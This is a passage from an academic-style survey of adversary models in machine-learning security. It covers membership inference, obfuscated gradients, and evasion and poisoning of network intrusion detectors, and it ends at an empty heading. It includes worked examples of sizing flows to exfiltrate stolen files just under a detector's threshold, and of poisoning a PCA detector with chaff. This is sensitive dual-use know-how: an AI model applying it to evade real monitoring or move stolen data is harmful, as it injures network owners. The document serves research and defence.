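An adversary can leave an option unused, but can't always undo the effects of using it. Suppose the operators log every access to the model file and retrain the detector whenever someone opens the file without a good reason. An insider who is able to open the file can still act as an outsider would by not opening it. If the insider has already opened it, a plan that works for an outsider against the original detector may fail against the retrained one.

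Operators may also treat people differently. If the company inspects engineers' laptops every evening but never inspects visitors' devices, an engineer can do what a visitor does only by connecting a visitor's device, and the threat model would have to list that as an operation.

The copying argument shows that a stronger adversary does at least as well as a weaker one against any fixed defense $d$: $V_d(A) \ge V_d(A')$. It doesn't establish how $V_d(A)$ compares with $V_{d'}(A')$ when the defenses differ. Suppose one company worries about insiders and retrains its detector every day, and insiders can evade it 10% of the time. Another company worries only about outsiders and retrains once a year, and outsiders can evade its detector 30% of the time. These figures don't show that outsiders are stronger, because an insider at the second company could copy the outsiders' attacks and succeed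 at least 30% of the time.

Poturalski and colleagues note in a footnote that security against a stronger adversary implies security against a weaker one, provided that the adversary may stay silent. The condition is probably needed because their specification requires that two neighboring devices be able to find each other in at least one possible course of events. An adversary who can't stop jamming the radio channel has fewer possible behaviors than one who chooses when to jam, so it counts as weaker. Yet it prevents discovery every time, while the stronger adversary might stay quiet. The stronger adversary can still copy the weaker one by jamming all the time, but the requirement concerns whether a good outcome is possible, not how bad an outcome the adversary can cause. Poturalski and colleagues consider adversaries who can't stay silent to be of no practical importance.

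The condition that causes the most trouble in practice is that $V$ ranges over all plans, including ones nobody has thought of. Researchers can measure only the attacks they have, so every measurement is a lower bound on $V$.

### Adversaries that nobody can rank

Suppose an insider can read the model file but can't send any traffic, and an outsider can send traffic but knows nothing about the model. Each has a capability the other lacks, so which one is stronger depends on the goal. The outsider might get stolen files past the detector, which the insider can't do alone. But the insider can obtain the parameters immediately, while the outsider needs hundreds of test flows and may end up with only an approximation.

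We should expect this dependence on the goal when neither adversary covers the other. If $A'$ can do or learn something that $A$ cannot, even by other means, then $A'$ does better when the goal is to do or learn exactly that. So an adversary who does at least as well as another for every goal and against every defense must, roughly speaking, cover the other.

Most pairs of adversaries are incomparable in a reasonably detailed threat model. With six capabilities that an adversary either has or lacks, there are 64 possible adversaries and 2,016 pairs of them. In 665 of those pairs, about a third, one adversary has all of the other's capabilities. With ten capabilities, the share falls to 11%.

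Two incomparable adversaries can still work together. The insider tells the outsider which transfer speed scores below 0.9, and the outsider sends the files. Together they have the union of their information and operations, and they can do something that neither could do reliably alone. When neither of two sources dominates, Fenaux and Kerschbaum combine them into a new source that returns both outputs. In one attack they describe, the adversary has both a model's scores and its architecture, since knowing one doesn't generally reveal the other.

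*Trust a Few* (2026), which computes the weakest assumptions that a security protocol needs, describes earlier work that arranges many adversary models in a lattice, a partial ordering in which any two adversaries have a weakest adversary at least as strong as both. Jacomme and Kremer built the lattice for multi-factor login from separate capabilities such as malware on a device, phishing, and users who skip steps. Analysts can rank protocols by the sets of adversaries they resist. This ranking is also partial, because one protocol may resist malware but not phishing, while the reverse may be true of another.

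### Is the insider "strictly stronger"?

Papernot and colleagues call the insider strictly "stronger" than the eavesdropper because the insider has much more information. Read literally, their example gives the insider (read, model file) and the eavesdropper (read, stored TCP dump), so neither covers the other. To be strictly stronger, the insider would need all of the eavesdropper's access, not just more information in total.

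The claim assumes that the insider can also see the traffic. The word "only" may hint at this, since it suggests that the insider has everything the eavesdropper has, and more. The assumption is plausible for an engineer who maintains the detector and debugs it with recordings. It is less plausible for a data scientist at the vendor, who may have the model but never see a customer's network. The data scientist can't reconstruct the traffic from the model's weights, so the eavesdropper is better able to find out which machines communicated last Tuesday.

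Given the premise, the insider covers the eavesdropper but not the reverse, so "strictly stronger" is correct. The term describes capability, and it implies that the insider does at least as well as the eavesdropper, but not necessarily better. For instance, if neither can send packets, both have zero chance of evading the detector.

### Does seeing the parameters help?

That example is trivial because the insider can't act. A harder case is membership inference, which means deciding whether a particular record was in a model's training data. An adversary might try to determine, for example, whether the operators trained the detector on a recorded flow between two named machines. A black-box adversary can only submit the record and observe the output, while a white-box adversary can read the parameters. The white-box adversary can also use them to compute any output, so it can do everything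 the black-box adversary can. Researchers disagree about whether access to the parameters makes the attack more successful.

#### The argument that the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argue that they don't. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be records, with $m_i = 1$ if the training set contains $z_i$ and $m_i = 0$ if not. Let $\ell(\theta, z)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on record $z$. Since training involves chance, Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that the probability of ending up with $\theta$ is proportional to

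$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,\ell(\theta, z_i)\right),$$

where $T$, the temperature, controls how random the training is. Parameters with a low total loss on the training data are more likely.

To decide whether $z_1$ was in the training set, the best possible adversary compares how likely $\theta$ is with $z_1$ and without it. The two expressions contain the same losses for all the other records, and these cancel. If $\gamma$ is the probability of membership before looking at the model, the log-odds that $z_1$ is a member, for any given set of other training records, are

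$$\frac{\tau(z_1) - \ell(\theta, z_1)}{T} + \log\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here, $\tau(z_1)$ is roughly the loss that models trained without $z_1$ typically have on it. It accounts for some records being easy to predict even when the model hasn't seen them. Suppose that models that haven't seen a flow typically have a loss of 0.5 on it, the detector's loss is 0.2, $T$ is 0.3, and the prior probability of membership is 50%. The log-odds of membership are then 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%.

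The adversary doesn't know which other records were in the training set, so the full result averages over the possibilities. The target model's parameters matter only through its losses, which a black-box adversary can observe. Sablayrolles and colleagues conclude that white-box access brings no benefit "asymptotically", which they suggest may explain why they knew of no white-box attack that beat the best black-box ones.

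The black-box adversary in this result sees the loss on the correct label. An adversary who sees only whether the detector raised an alarm has less information, and the theorem does not show that this adversary is as strong as the insider.

#### The objection

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, accept the derivation but reject its assumption about training. Developers train most neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly picks a small random batch of records and moves the parameters a step in the direction that reduces the batch's loss. The assumed probabilities suit a different procedure, in which the steps shrink toward zero and the developer adds carefully designed random noise. In ordinary SGD, the steps stay finite and are often large, and the noise comes from the choice of batches.

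Using recent results on how SGD behaves near a minimum of the loss, Suri and colleagues derive a different optimal score. It includes the loss, but also terms that depend on two further quantities:

$$\frac{\ell(\theta, z_1)}{1+\mu} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,(I_1 + I_2 + I_3 + I_4).$$

$\lambda$ is the step size, and $\mu$ is the momentum, which sets how much of each step carries over to the next. $I_1$ measures how far training on $z_1$ would push the parameters, and $I_2$ measures how well that push aligns with the influence of the other training data. To compute $I_1$ and $I_2$, the adversary needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), and a black-box adversary who sees only the loss has neither. The last two terms come from a penalty on large parameters and are usually tiny.

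This theorem assumes that the loss is approximately quadratic near the minimum, that training has settled down, and that removing one record leaves the minimum loss and the Hessian unchanged. The optimal adversary also needs to know the training settings as well as the parameters, and the model file may not include those settings.

#### What the experiments found

Suri and colleagues turned their score into an attack called IHA and compared it with three others. LOSS uses only the target model's loss on the record. SIF, an earlier white-box attack, measures the record's influence on the model. LiRA, a strong black-box attack, trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. The numbers below are the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

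| Attack | Access to the model | Customer purchases | Handwritten digits | Clothing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS | Black-box | 0.531 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| SIF | White-box | 0.531 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| LiRA | Black-box | 0.644 | 0.568 | 0.578 |
| IHA | White-box | 0.703 | 0.542 | 0.594 |

On the purchase data, the difference is larger when false positives have to be rare. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-members, IHA found 13.7% of members and LiRA found 4.7%. On the clothing data, IHA's advantage is within the reported uncertainty. On the digit data, LiRA did better. That result fits the theory poorly, because Suri and colleagues had chosen that task and model to match the theory's assumption of a quadratic loss.

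IHA's adversary also knows every other record in the training set. Without that knowledge, the attack's performance drops severely, and Suri and colleagues say its threat model isn't comparable with LiRA's. To separate the effect of this knowledge from that of access to the parameters, they ran black-box attacks with the same knowledge on a smaller set of purchases. IHA scored 0.791 and the better black-box attack 0.737, which suggests that access to the parameters helps. In a further test, IHA still scored 0.779 without the loss term, so most of its performance on this task came from quantities that require the parameters.

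The score of a single attack can be a poor measure of an adversary's strength. In the same comparison, ordinary LiRA, without knowledge of the other records, scored 0.767, while a version adapted to use that knowledge scored 0.633. An adversary who knew the other records could have ignored them and run ordinary LiRA, so the additional knowledge can't have lowered the best achievable score. The adapted attack used only reference models trained without the target record, while ordinary LiRA used both models trained with it and models trained without it.

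#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers disagree about how much attention white-box attacks deserve. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) studies only black-box attacks, arguing that they are nearly as effective as white-box attacks and that real attackers seldom have the model's parameters. *ImpMIA* (2025), which introduces a white-box attack, argues that anyone can be a white-box adversary because many developers now publish their models' weights. *LeakBoost* (2026) lists insiders, debugging interfaces and outside auditors as realistic cases of white-box access, but warns that such access doesn't guarantee success, for example against a model that generalizes well.

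For language models, the measured results are mixed. *AttenMIA* (2026) reports that a white-box attack using attention, the internal weights with which a model relates words to one another, significantly outperforms attacks based on the model's confidence in its output. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports a black-box attack based on overlaps between short word sequences (n-grams). On one data set, this attack beat the tested white-box attacks for every model. Anyone with the parameters could also run the n-gram attack, so this result shows that the white-box attacks were poor on that data set.

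Parameters may be especially useful to an adversary who sees several versions of a model. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) derives attacks for this case. A white-box adversary with two consecutive sets of parameters can compute exactly how the model changed and compare that change with the one the target record would have caused. A black-box adversary sees only how the loss on the record changed. An insider who can copy the detector's parameters before and after an update can make the white-box comparison, provided that the record affected only that update.

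#### Seeing every step of training

Research on differential privacy provides a clearer example of greater access not making an adversary more successful. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the result of training. A common way to achieve it is DP-SGD, which adds noise at each step of SGD. Auditors check the limit by attacking the model and comparing the leakage they find with the theoretical maximum.

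Some auditors see all the intermediate models, and others see only the final one. For years, audits of the final model found much less leakage than the maximum. Either hiding the intermediate models protects the data, or the attacks were weak. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) supports the second explanation by closing much of the gap with a better attack. (It lets the auditor choose the parameters from which training starts, which arguably makes the auditor a stronger adversary too.)

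*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) shows that an adversary who can insert a crafted gradient into every training step learns as much from the final model as from all the intermediate ones, so hiding the intermediate models adds no privacy. If the adversary can insert gradients only at some steps, this holds only under special conditions, including a loss function designed by the adversary. *It's Our Loss* (2024) also constructs a loss function for which hiding the intermediate models adds no privacy. These results show that for certain adversaries and training tasks, $V(A) = V(A')$ even though $A$ sees strictly more. Intermediate models may still help the adversary in other cases.

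### When a white-box attack does worse

In tests of evasion, attacks that use the model's parameters sometimes do worse than attacks that don't. An adversary who knows the parameters can still run any attack that doesn't use them, so this result can't mean that the adversary is weaker. The white-box attack must have missed adversarial examples that the adversary could have found.

Most white-box evasion attacks follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input moves the model's output fastest. Suppose the detector rounds bytes per packet to the nearest hundred before scoring a flow. Changing the value from 1,200 to 1,190 doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and an insider's attack that follows it stops immediately. An outsider who tries 1,000 and then 800 may find a value that doesn't trigger the alarm. If a researcher ran only these two attacks,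 the outsider would appear stronger than the insider.

The insider can easily fix this mistake by computing the score with rounding but the gradient as if there were none, because the rounded value is always close to the unrounded one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) developed this technique for image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They also developed techniques for defenses that randomize the input or pass it through so many steps that the gradient vanishes or explodes. For a randomized defense, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

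"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) tested nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box adversaries. Seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, while staying within each defense's stated limits on the adversary. Used alone, the six defenses left models with between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack.

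Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defense is hiding its gradients. One is that black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, which they consider suspicious because a white-box attacker can copy any black-box attack. Two others, which follow from similar reasoning about the attacker's budget, are that one-step attacks do better than attacks that take many steps, and that letting the attacker change the image more doesn't raise the success rate. (Copying alone implies only that the rate shouldn't fall.) The last two are that an attack with no limit on changes doesn't always succeed, and that random guessing finds successful inputs where following the gradient doesn't.

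A defense can cause this problem unintentionally. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) examines a model trained on single-step attacks. The model resisted white-box single-step attacks well but made more errors when the attacker prepared the images on another model. Training had made the model's gradient less informative.

However, a defense can pass all five checks without being robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) presents one that gets most of its apparent robustness from random noise in the gradient, and an attack that averages over the noise breaks it.

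Comparing the success rates of published attacks does not reliably show which adversary is stronger, because the attacks can differ in more than the information available to the adversary. In the survey by Fenaux and Kerschbaum, an attack that saw only labels succeeded 99.5% of the time on undefended classifiers of everyday photographs, while attacks that used the model's parameters succeeded between 95.6% and 100% of the time. The attacks also targeted different models and limited changes to the image in different ways, so their adversaries had different budgets as well as different information.

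A tester can use the copying argument to correct results of this kind. Let $m(A)$ be the highest success rate measured with any attack designed for adversary $A$. Since $A$ can also use every attack designed for the adversaries it covers,

$$V(A) \ge \max\{\,m(A') : A \text{ covers } A'\,\}.$$

If the best known white-box attack evades a detector 20% of the time and the best known black-box attack evades it 35% of the time, the white-box adversary's success rate is at least 35%, because that adversary can also run the black-box attack. The true rate could be much higher, and failed attacks can't rule that out, however many are tried.

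### Chosen plaintexts and chosen ciphertexts

Cryptographers order adversaries in a similar way, but they can often prove a limit on how well any efficient attack can do. In a standard test of an encryption scheme, the adversary picks two messages and receives the encryption of one, chosen by coin toss. The adversary wins by guessing which message was encrypted. The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary can win noticeably more than half the time.

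A chosen-plaintext adversary can have any message encrypted before guessing what a target ciphertext encrypts. A chosen-ciphertext adversary can also have any ciphertext decrypted except the target. It can act as a chosen-plaintext adversary by never asking for a decryption. Security against chosen-ciphertext adversaries therefore implies security against chosen-plaintext adversaries.

A small change to any scheme that is secure against chosen plaintexts shows that the difference matters. The new scheme adds a 0 to the end of every ciphertext, and decryption ignores the last digit. A chosen-ciphertext adversary who receives $c0$ asks for the decryption of $c1$, which the rules allow because it is a different ciphertext. The answer is the original message, so the adversary always wins.

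The change does not help a chosen-plaintext adversary. If an efficient chosen-plaintext attack could break the new scheme, anyone could use it to break the original by adding a 0 to each ciphertext before passing it to the attack. Since the original is secure, no such attack exists or can be invented.

If secure schemes exist at all, the stronger adversary, who can request decryptions, does better against at least one scheme. But against a scheme that is secure against chosen ciphertexts, both adversaries win about half the time, and requesting decryptions gives almost no advantage. In cryptography too, whether additional access helps depends on the target, but proofs establish which case applies, under stated assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

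Nobody has a comparable upper limit on $V(A)$ for most learned detectors, but a few exist for narrow settings. For example, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the average movement of a detector's centroid holds, under its assumptions, whatever points the adversary sends.

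## The insider and the eavesdropper in network intrusion detection

Without a proven limit on what adversaries can do to a learned detector, researchers compare adversaries by running attacks against it. A fair comparison keeps the detector the same and changes only what the adversary knows or can do.

Suppose the insider also has the eavesdropper's recordings, which makes the insider strictly stronger. The table lists both adversaries with and without the ability to send packets.

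| Adversary | Knows | Can do | Vectors that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper who only listens | Sizes, times and addresses of recorded packets | Read the stored TCP dump | Finding out which machines communicate; training a substitute model |
| Eavesdropper who also sends | The same | Read the dump, write to the network | Imitating normal traffic; adding traffic to the next training set |
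| Insider who only reads | The same, plus features, parameters and threshold | Read the dump and the model file | Computing the score of any plan; testing whether a flow was in the training data |
| Insider who also sends | The same as the reading insider | Read both, write to the network | Sending traffic that scores just low enough; adding traffic to the next training set |

To evade the detector, the insider and the eavesdropper must both send traffic, because reading the model file or listening does not by itself change a verdict. We therefore assume that each of them controls the laptop with the stolen files.

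### A worked example

Consider an invented detector with two features and the formula

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{kilobytes} + 0.1 \times \text{seconds}.$$

The detector raises an alert when a flow scores above 10. The intruder has 480 kB of files to move and would normally send them in flows of 24 kB that last 20 seconds. Each of these flows would score 12 + 2 = 14 and trigger an alert.

The insider reads the weights and the threshold, keeps the duration at 20 seconds and calculates that the largest size that passes is 16 kB, which scores 8 + 2 = 10. The eavesdropper knows only that normal flows average 8 kB and 12 seconds. Copying those values gives a score of 4 + 1.2 = 5.2.

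| Plan | Each flow | Score | Flows needed for 480 kB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 24 kB in 20 s | 14 (alert) | 20 |
| Eavesdropper | 8 kB in 12 s | 5.2 | 60 |
| Insider | 16 kB in 20 s | 10 | 30 |
| Insider who also shortens the flows | 19.2 kB in 4 s | 10 | 25 |

Both adversaries get the files out, but the eavesdropper needs twice as many flows as the insider because each of its flows scores 4.8 points less than it could.

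The last row shows another use of the parameters. Both weights are positive, so a longer flow scores higher. An intruder who assumes that slow transfers look harmless would raise the score by slowing down, while the insider knows to speed up.

The example gives the eavesdropper only averages, but an eavesdropper would normally see individual flows too. If the recordings contain many flows of 15 kB and 15 seconds, which score 9, the eavesdropper could copy those and finish in 32 flows.

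#### When ignorance prevents the attack

Here ignorance only makes the attack slower, but the intruder may not have the extra time. Suppose the flows all run between the same two ports, so the intruder has to pause for 31 seconds between them to make the flow meter close each record. The insider's 30 flows then take about 25 minutes and the eavesdropper's 60 take about 42. If the intruder has half an hour, only the insider can move all the files.

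The detector might also have a feature that the eavesdropper didn't think to copy. Suppose it counts the flows to each outside server and raises an alert when there are more than 40 in an hour. The insider has seen the feature list and stays at 30. The eavesdropper triggers an alert with the 41st flow, although 320 kB has left the network by then.

An intruder who can't divide an attack has less room for error. Suppose an 18 kB file has to travel in a single flow. The eavesdropper can't copy the normal size, and copying the normal duration of 12 seconds gives 9 + 1.2 = 10.2, which triggers an alert. The insider can calculate that the file will pass if it arrives within 10 seconds.

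### Learning what is normal by listening

*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) describes how an attacker could imitate normal traffic to evade detectors that examine the bytes inside packets. The case study is PAYL, a detector that records how often each byte value occurs in normal packets, with a separate profile for each port and packet length. Attack packets tend to stand out because they contain code, which has different byte frequencies from ordinary requests.

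In their scenario, the adversary has taken over a computer that regularly communicates with a server in another organization, and wants to get an attack past PAYL, the detector that protects the server. The adversary records normal traffic to the server and applies PAYL's learning method to it, producing an "artificial profile" that should be close to the real one. The adversary then re-encodes and pads the attack so that its byte frequencies fit the artificial profile.

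This adversary is an eavesdropper who also knows which detector the organization uses, perhaps from purchase records or trial and error, and knows its algorithm. They have never seen the trained profile and don't know the exact alarm threshold. Fogla and colleagues argue that the adversary can estimate the threshold from a rough idea of how many false alarms operators will tolerate.

In theory, the adversary could evade the detector after recording a single packet. If an attack packet has exactly the same statistics as a normal packet that raises no alarm, the detector must treat the two alike, whatever its parameters and threshold. An insider who could read the profile would have no better chance of getting that packet through. In practice, an exact match is hard to achieve, and recording more packets brings the artificial profile closer to the real one. An adversary who knows what service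 the server runs may not need to eavesdrop, because they can generate ordinary requests and learn from those. This is useful on a switched network, where other people's traffic is harder to record.

Blending in has a drawback here too, because padding makes the attack larger and an unusually large transfer is suspicious. Fogla and colleagues show that finding the encoding with the least padding is very hard in certain cases, so their attack uses an approximate method. It still evaded PAYL effectively in their experiments. But the packets matched normal traffic only in the statistics that PAYL measures, and Fogla and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of detectors, such as ones that look for executable code in a packet, might catch the attack.

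### What listening adds to poisoning

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) compares poisoning attacks by adversaries with different amounts of information about the same network. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes the experiments in detail.

The detector monitors a backbone network, which carries traffic between cities, for denial-of-service attacks that flood a victim with traffic. Its data came from Abilene, a US backbone with 12 nodes. The operators measured the volume of traffic on each of 54 links every five minutes, giving 2,016 measurements per link in a week. The adversary wants to flood a victim through one of the 144 routes from an entry node to an exit node without triggering an alarm.

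The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. On Abilene, four directions account for most of the variation in all 54 link volumes. Let $x$ be the current volumes, $\bar{x}$ their average in the training data, and $P$ the projection onto the four directions. The detector raises an alarm if

$$\lVert (x-\bar{x}) - P(x-\bar{x}) \rVert^2 > Q,$$

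where $Q$ is a threshold. In words, it subtracts the average, removes whatever lies along the four usual directions, and measures what remains. The operators retrain it every week on the previous week's traffic.

The adversary can exploit this by sending extra traffic, called chaff, along the target route in varying amounts during the training week. PCA finds the directions in which traffic varies most, so the chaff turns one of them toward that route. When the adversary later floods the route, more of the flood lies along a direction that the detector removes, and the remainder may stay below $Q$.

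Nelson considers three adversaries:

- The uninformed adversary knows nothing about the traffic. In each interval, chance decides whether to add a fixed amount of chaff or none.
- The locally informed adversary sees the volume on the link where the chaff enters. This adversary adds chaff only when the volume is above a set level, usually the average, and adds more the further above it is.
- The globally informed adversary knows the volume on every link, including future volumes, and can add chaff anywhere. Nelson calls these capabilities impossible to achieve, and uses them to study the limits of the attack.

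#### Why timing matters

An invented example shows why seeing the link's traffic helps an adversary. Suppose the traffic volume is equally likely to be 90 or 110 in each interval, so the average is 100 and the variance is 100. Both adversaries add 20 units of chaff half the time, which increases the average volume by 10%. The uninformed adversary adds it at random, and the variance rises to 200. The locally informed adversary adds it only when the volume is 110, so the total is either 90 or 130 and the variance rises to 400.

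In general, if $a$ is the chaff,

$$\operatorname{Var}(x+a) = \operatorname{Var}(x) + \operatorname{Var}(a) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(x,a).$$

Random chaff has no covariance with the existing traffic, so the last term is zero. An adversary who can see the link makes that term positive without sending more chaff.

On clean data, the PCA detector missed 3.67% of floods. Huang and colleagues report that the locally informed adversary raised this to 28% with chaff that increased the average volume on the affected links by 10%. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, gives 24% for the same increase in volume. In those experiments, 4% more traffic was enough to double the share of missed floods, and chaff timed by the volume on the link worked better than random chaff.

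All three adversaries know that the operators use a PCA detector, and "uninformed" means uninformed about the traffic. The first two adversaries differ only in what an eavesdropper learns by listening to one link. The globally informed adversary is closer to the insider, because someone who knows the algorithm and all the training data in advance can compute the detector's parameters before it is trained.

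The globally informed adversary can also add chaff on other routes, so a better result might not come from information alone. However, when Nelson solved a simplified version of this adversary's problem, the best plan put chaff only on the links of the target route. This suggests that the extra ability would not help, and that information would be the only relevant difference from the locally informed adversary. This conclusion is tentative because the simplification requires an assumption about the traffic that Nelson says does not hold in practice.

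#### Patience and a sturdier detector

An adversary who can add only a little chaff at first can compensate by attacking over a longer period. In what the group calls a "boiling frog" attack, the adversary starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. Before retraining, the operators discard any traffic that the current detector flags, but a detector trained on slightly poisoned data lets slightly more poison into the next training set. In the 2008 experiments, the attack reached a 50% chance of evasion in three weeks, with volume growing by 5% each week.

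The defense, also called Antidote, changes how the detector measures variation. PCA uses the variance, which one extreme value can dominate. Antidote uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. For the volumes 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If an adversary changes the 14 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 39.6 but the median absolute deviation stays at 1. An adversary would have to control half the data to change the median absolute deviation by an arbitrary amount.

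Nelson reports that moderate amounts of chaff brought the PCA detector close to random guessing, while Antidote lost much less accuracy. On clean data, Antidote did almost as well as PCA. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later account of the work, adds that Antidote also has a significantly lower false positive rate than PCA under poisoning. Antidote reduces what any of the three adversaries can achieve by poisoning the training data, without hiding anything from them.

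### Guessing the features

The adversaries in these experiments know which numbers the detector computes from traffic. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies evasion both with and without that knowledge. Its attacker can change only traffic from machines the attacker controls, and gets no feedback from the detector.

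The attacker wants traffic that passes the detector, still does its job and doesn't cost much more to send. With $T(z)$ again standing for the versions of the traffic $z$ that would still work, and $\varphi$ for the computation of features, the attacker looks for the $z'$ in $T(z)$ that minimizes

$$\hat{h}(\hat{\varphi}(z')) + \lambda\, c(z', z),$$

where $h$ is the model's score, the hats mark the attacker's imitations, $c$ is the cost of the change and $\lambda$ is its weight. An insider could remove both hats. The attacker that Han and colleagues call gray-box knows the features, so $\hat{\varphi} = \varphi$, but has to imitate the model. The black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the features and must imitate both. Han and colleagues consider the gray-box attacker less extreme than it may seem, since developers often publish their features.

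Nobody can run the feature computation backward, so Han and colleagues split the problem in two. The attacker first uses the substitute model to find feature values near the border between benign and malicious, then searches the possible changes to the traffic for a version whose features come closest to those values.

They tested the attack on six kinds of classifier and on Kitsune, a leading detector at the time, using features computed from single packets and from flows. Against Kitsune, more than 97% of the malicious traffic evaded detection in half the cases. This shows that an attacker who has never seen the model or its output can often evade detection. It doesn't show how much the attacker gained by knowing the features, because that requires comparing the gray-box and black-box attackers on the same detector and malicious traffic.

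Han and colleagues also propose a defense: measure how far an attacker can manipulate each feature and remove the most vulnerable ones. This cut the evasion rate by more than 50% in most cases. The defense works only if some useful features are hard to manipulate. In the invented detector with two features, the sender controls both size and duration, so removing them would leave no features to train on.

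#### A test from 2026

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, from June 2026, also gives different adversaries different knowledge, but for a practical reason. Its attacker has full knowledge of the neural networks, including their gradients. For the random forest, a model made of many decision trees, the attacker has only similar data and uses it to train a substitute model. Because the attacker's knowledge changes with the type of model, comparing the results can't isolate the effect of that knowledge. The random forest might do better because it is more robust or because its attacker knew less.

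The paper argues that a model that withstands white-box attacks will necessarily resist black-box ones. This follows if the model withstands every possible white-box attack, but not if it withstands only the few that a test covers.

The attacks also change feature values instead of packets, by up to 0.1 on a normalized scale. The paper describes these as modest changes to packet timing, sizes or counts that an attacker could plausibly make, but leaves testing with real traffic to future work. Whether 0.1 is modest depends on the range of the feature. If flow duration ranges from zero to 30 minutes, 0.1 is three minutes, which is a lot for a flow that lasts 40 seconds.

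Pooling results from several papers doesn't solve the problem either. Ennaji and colleagues note that studies of learned network detectors use different data sets, measures and settings, which makes their findings hard to compare.

### Is the insider realistic?

In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) object that much of this research assumes adversaries that organizations are unlikely to meet. They consider an attacker who already controls a machine inside the network and wants to stay undetected, much like the intruder with the laptop. They describe the attacker's power over a detector using five elements, which the table applies to the two adversaries who can send packets.

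| Element | Possible forms | Eavesdropper | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No access, read, write | Can read any part that the recordings overlap | The same |
| Feature set | No, partial or full knowledge | Partial, by guessing | Full |
| Detection model | No, partial or full knowledge | None | Full |
| Oracle (feedback on chosen inputs) | Absent, limited, unlimited | Absent, unless the attacker can see connections being blocked | Unlimited, on a private copy |
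| Manipulation depth | Traffic or feature values | Traffic | Traffic |

(If the operators retrain on live traffic, both adversaries can also write to the training data indirectly.)

Apruzzese and colleagues expect most attackers to know some of the features, because network detectors tend to measure similar things. Learning all of them is harder, and even access to the training data may not reveal them, since an organization might store raw packet captures and compute the features just before training.

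Feedback is hard for the attacker to get for two reasons. First, each test flow is suspicious traffic that other defenses might notice, so the attacker has to send few of them and spread them over days or weeks. Second, alerts go to the security staff, so the attacker sees only how the staff respond, possibly much later. A system that blocks connections automatically gives faster feedback, but the attacker has to know that it acts on the detector's alerts. These obstacles would make it much harder to complete the 560 queries needed to locate the boundary of a linear detector with 28 features.

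Combining the five elements, they rank attacks by feasibility, roughly as follows:

1. The most realistic attacker changes real traffic, knows some of the features, and has no feedback and no access to training data. Someone of average skill can do this cheaply.
2. An attacker can buy the same commercial detector as the target organization and experiment on it. This takes skill, money and motivation.
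3. It is unrealistic for an attacker to obtain the model or training data of a detector that the organization built itself, to know all the features, or to use the live detector for feedback.
4. The least realistic attacks need power over a commercial detector's model or its vendor's training data, or set feature values directly.

The eavesdropper who also sends packets is near the top of this ranking, and the insider is near the bottom. Apruzzese and colleagues say that any attack is possible and that the ranking reflects the resources each one requires. They base it on how organizations typically deploy detectors, not on counts of real incidents.

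Apruzzese and colleagues dismiss indirect poisoning because attackers who can't read the training data can't be sure their traffic ends up in it. That is true, but the locally informed adversary in the Antidote experiments never reads the training data and still succeeds much of the time. That detector trained on all the traffic from the previous week, so the attacker's chaff was in the training set unless something removed it. Their argument against indirect poisoning is stronger if the operators select the training data by hand.

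#### Control and knowledge

Their strongest argument against the insider is that an attacker who has taken over the detector, which is among the best protected machines on a network, can switch it off or delete its alerts. A rational attacker would then have no reason to calculate that a flow of 16 kB scores exactly 10.

This is convincing for an attacker who can alter the detector. But the insider in Papernot and colleagues' example has access only to the model, and being able to read a file doesn't imply permission to change it. Many organizations would give an auditor, or an engineer who investigates false alarms, a copy of the model without any control over the running system. Such a person can't delete an alert. They can use their knowledge against the detector only by choosing traffic that it will miss or by telling someone else what to send.

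Apruzzese and colleagues define power over the model as knowledge of it, and exclude attackers who modify it. But they say such power over a commercial detector is unrealistic because the attacker would have to modify the detector. That reason doesn't apply to an attacker who only reads the detector.

An attacker who reaches the detector's machine may find only compiled software, with the readable source code stored elsewhere. This makes a break-in less rewarding, but it also means that the organization has to protect more than one machine. Developers' computers, backups and test systems may all hold parts of the detector, and an attacker who finds a copy on one of them can study it without touching the machine that runs the detector.

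#### Leaked and purchased detectors

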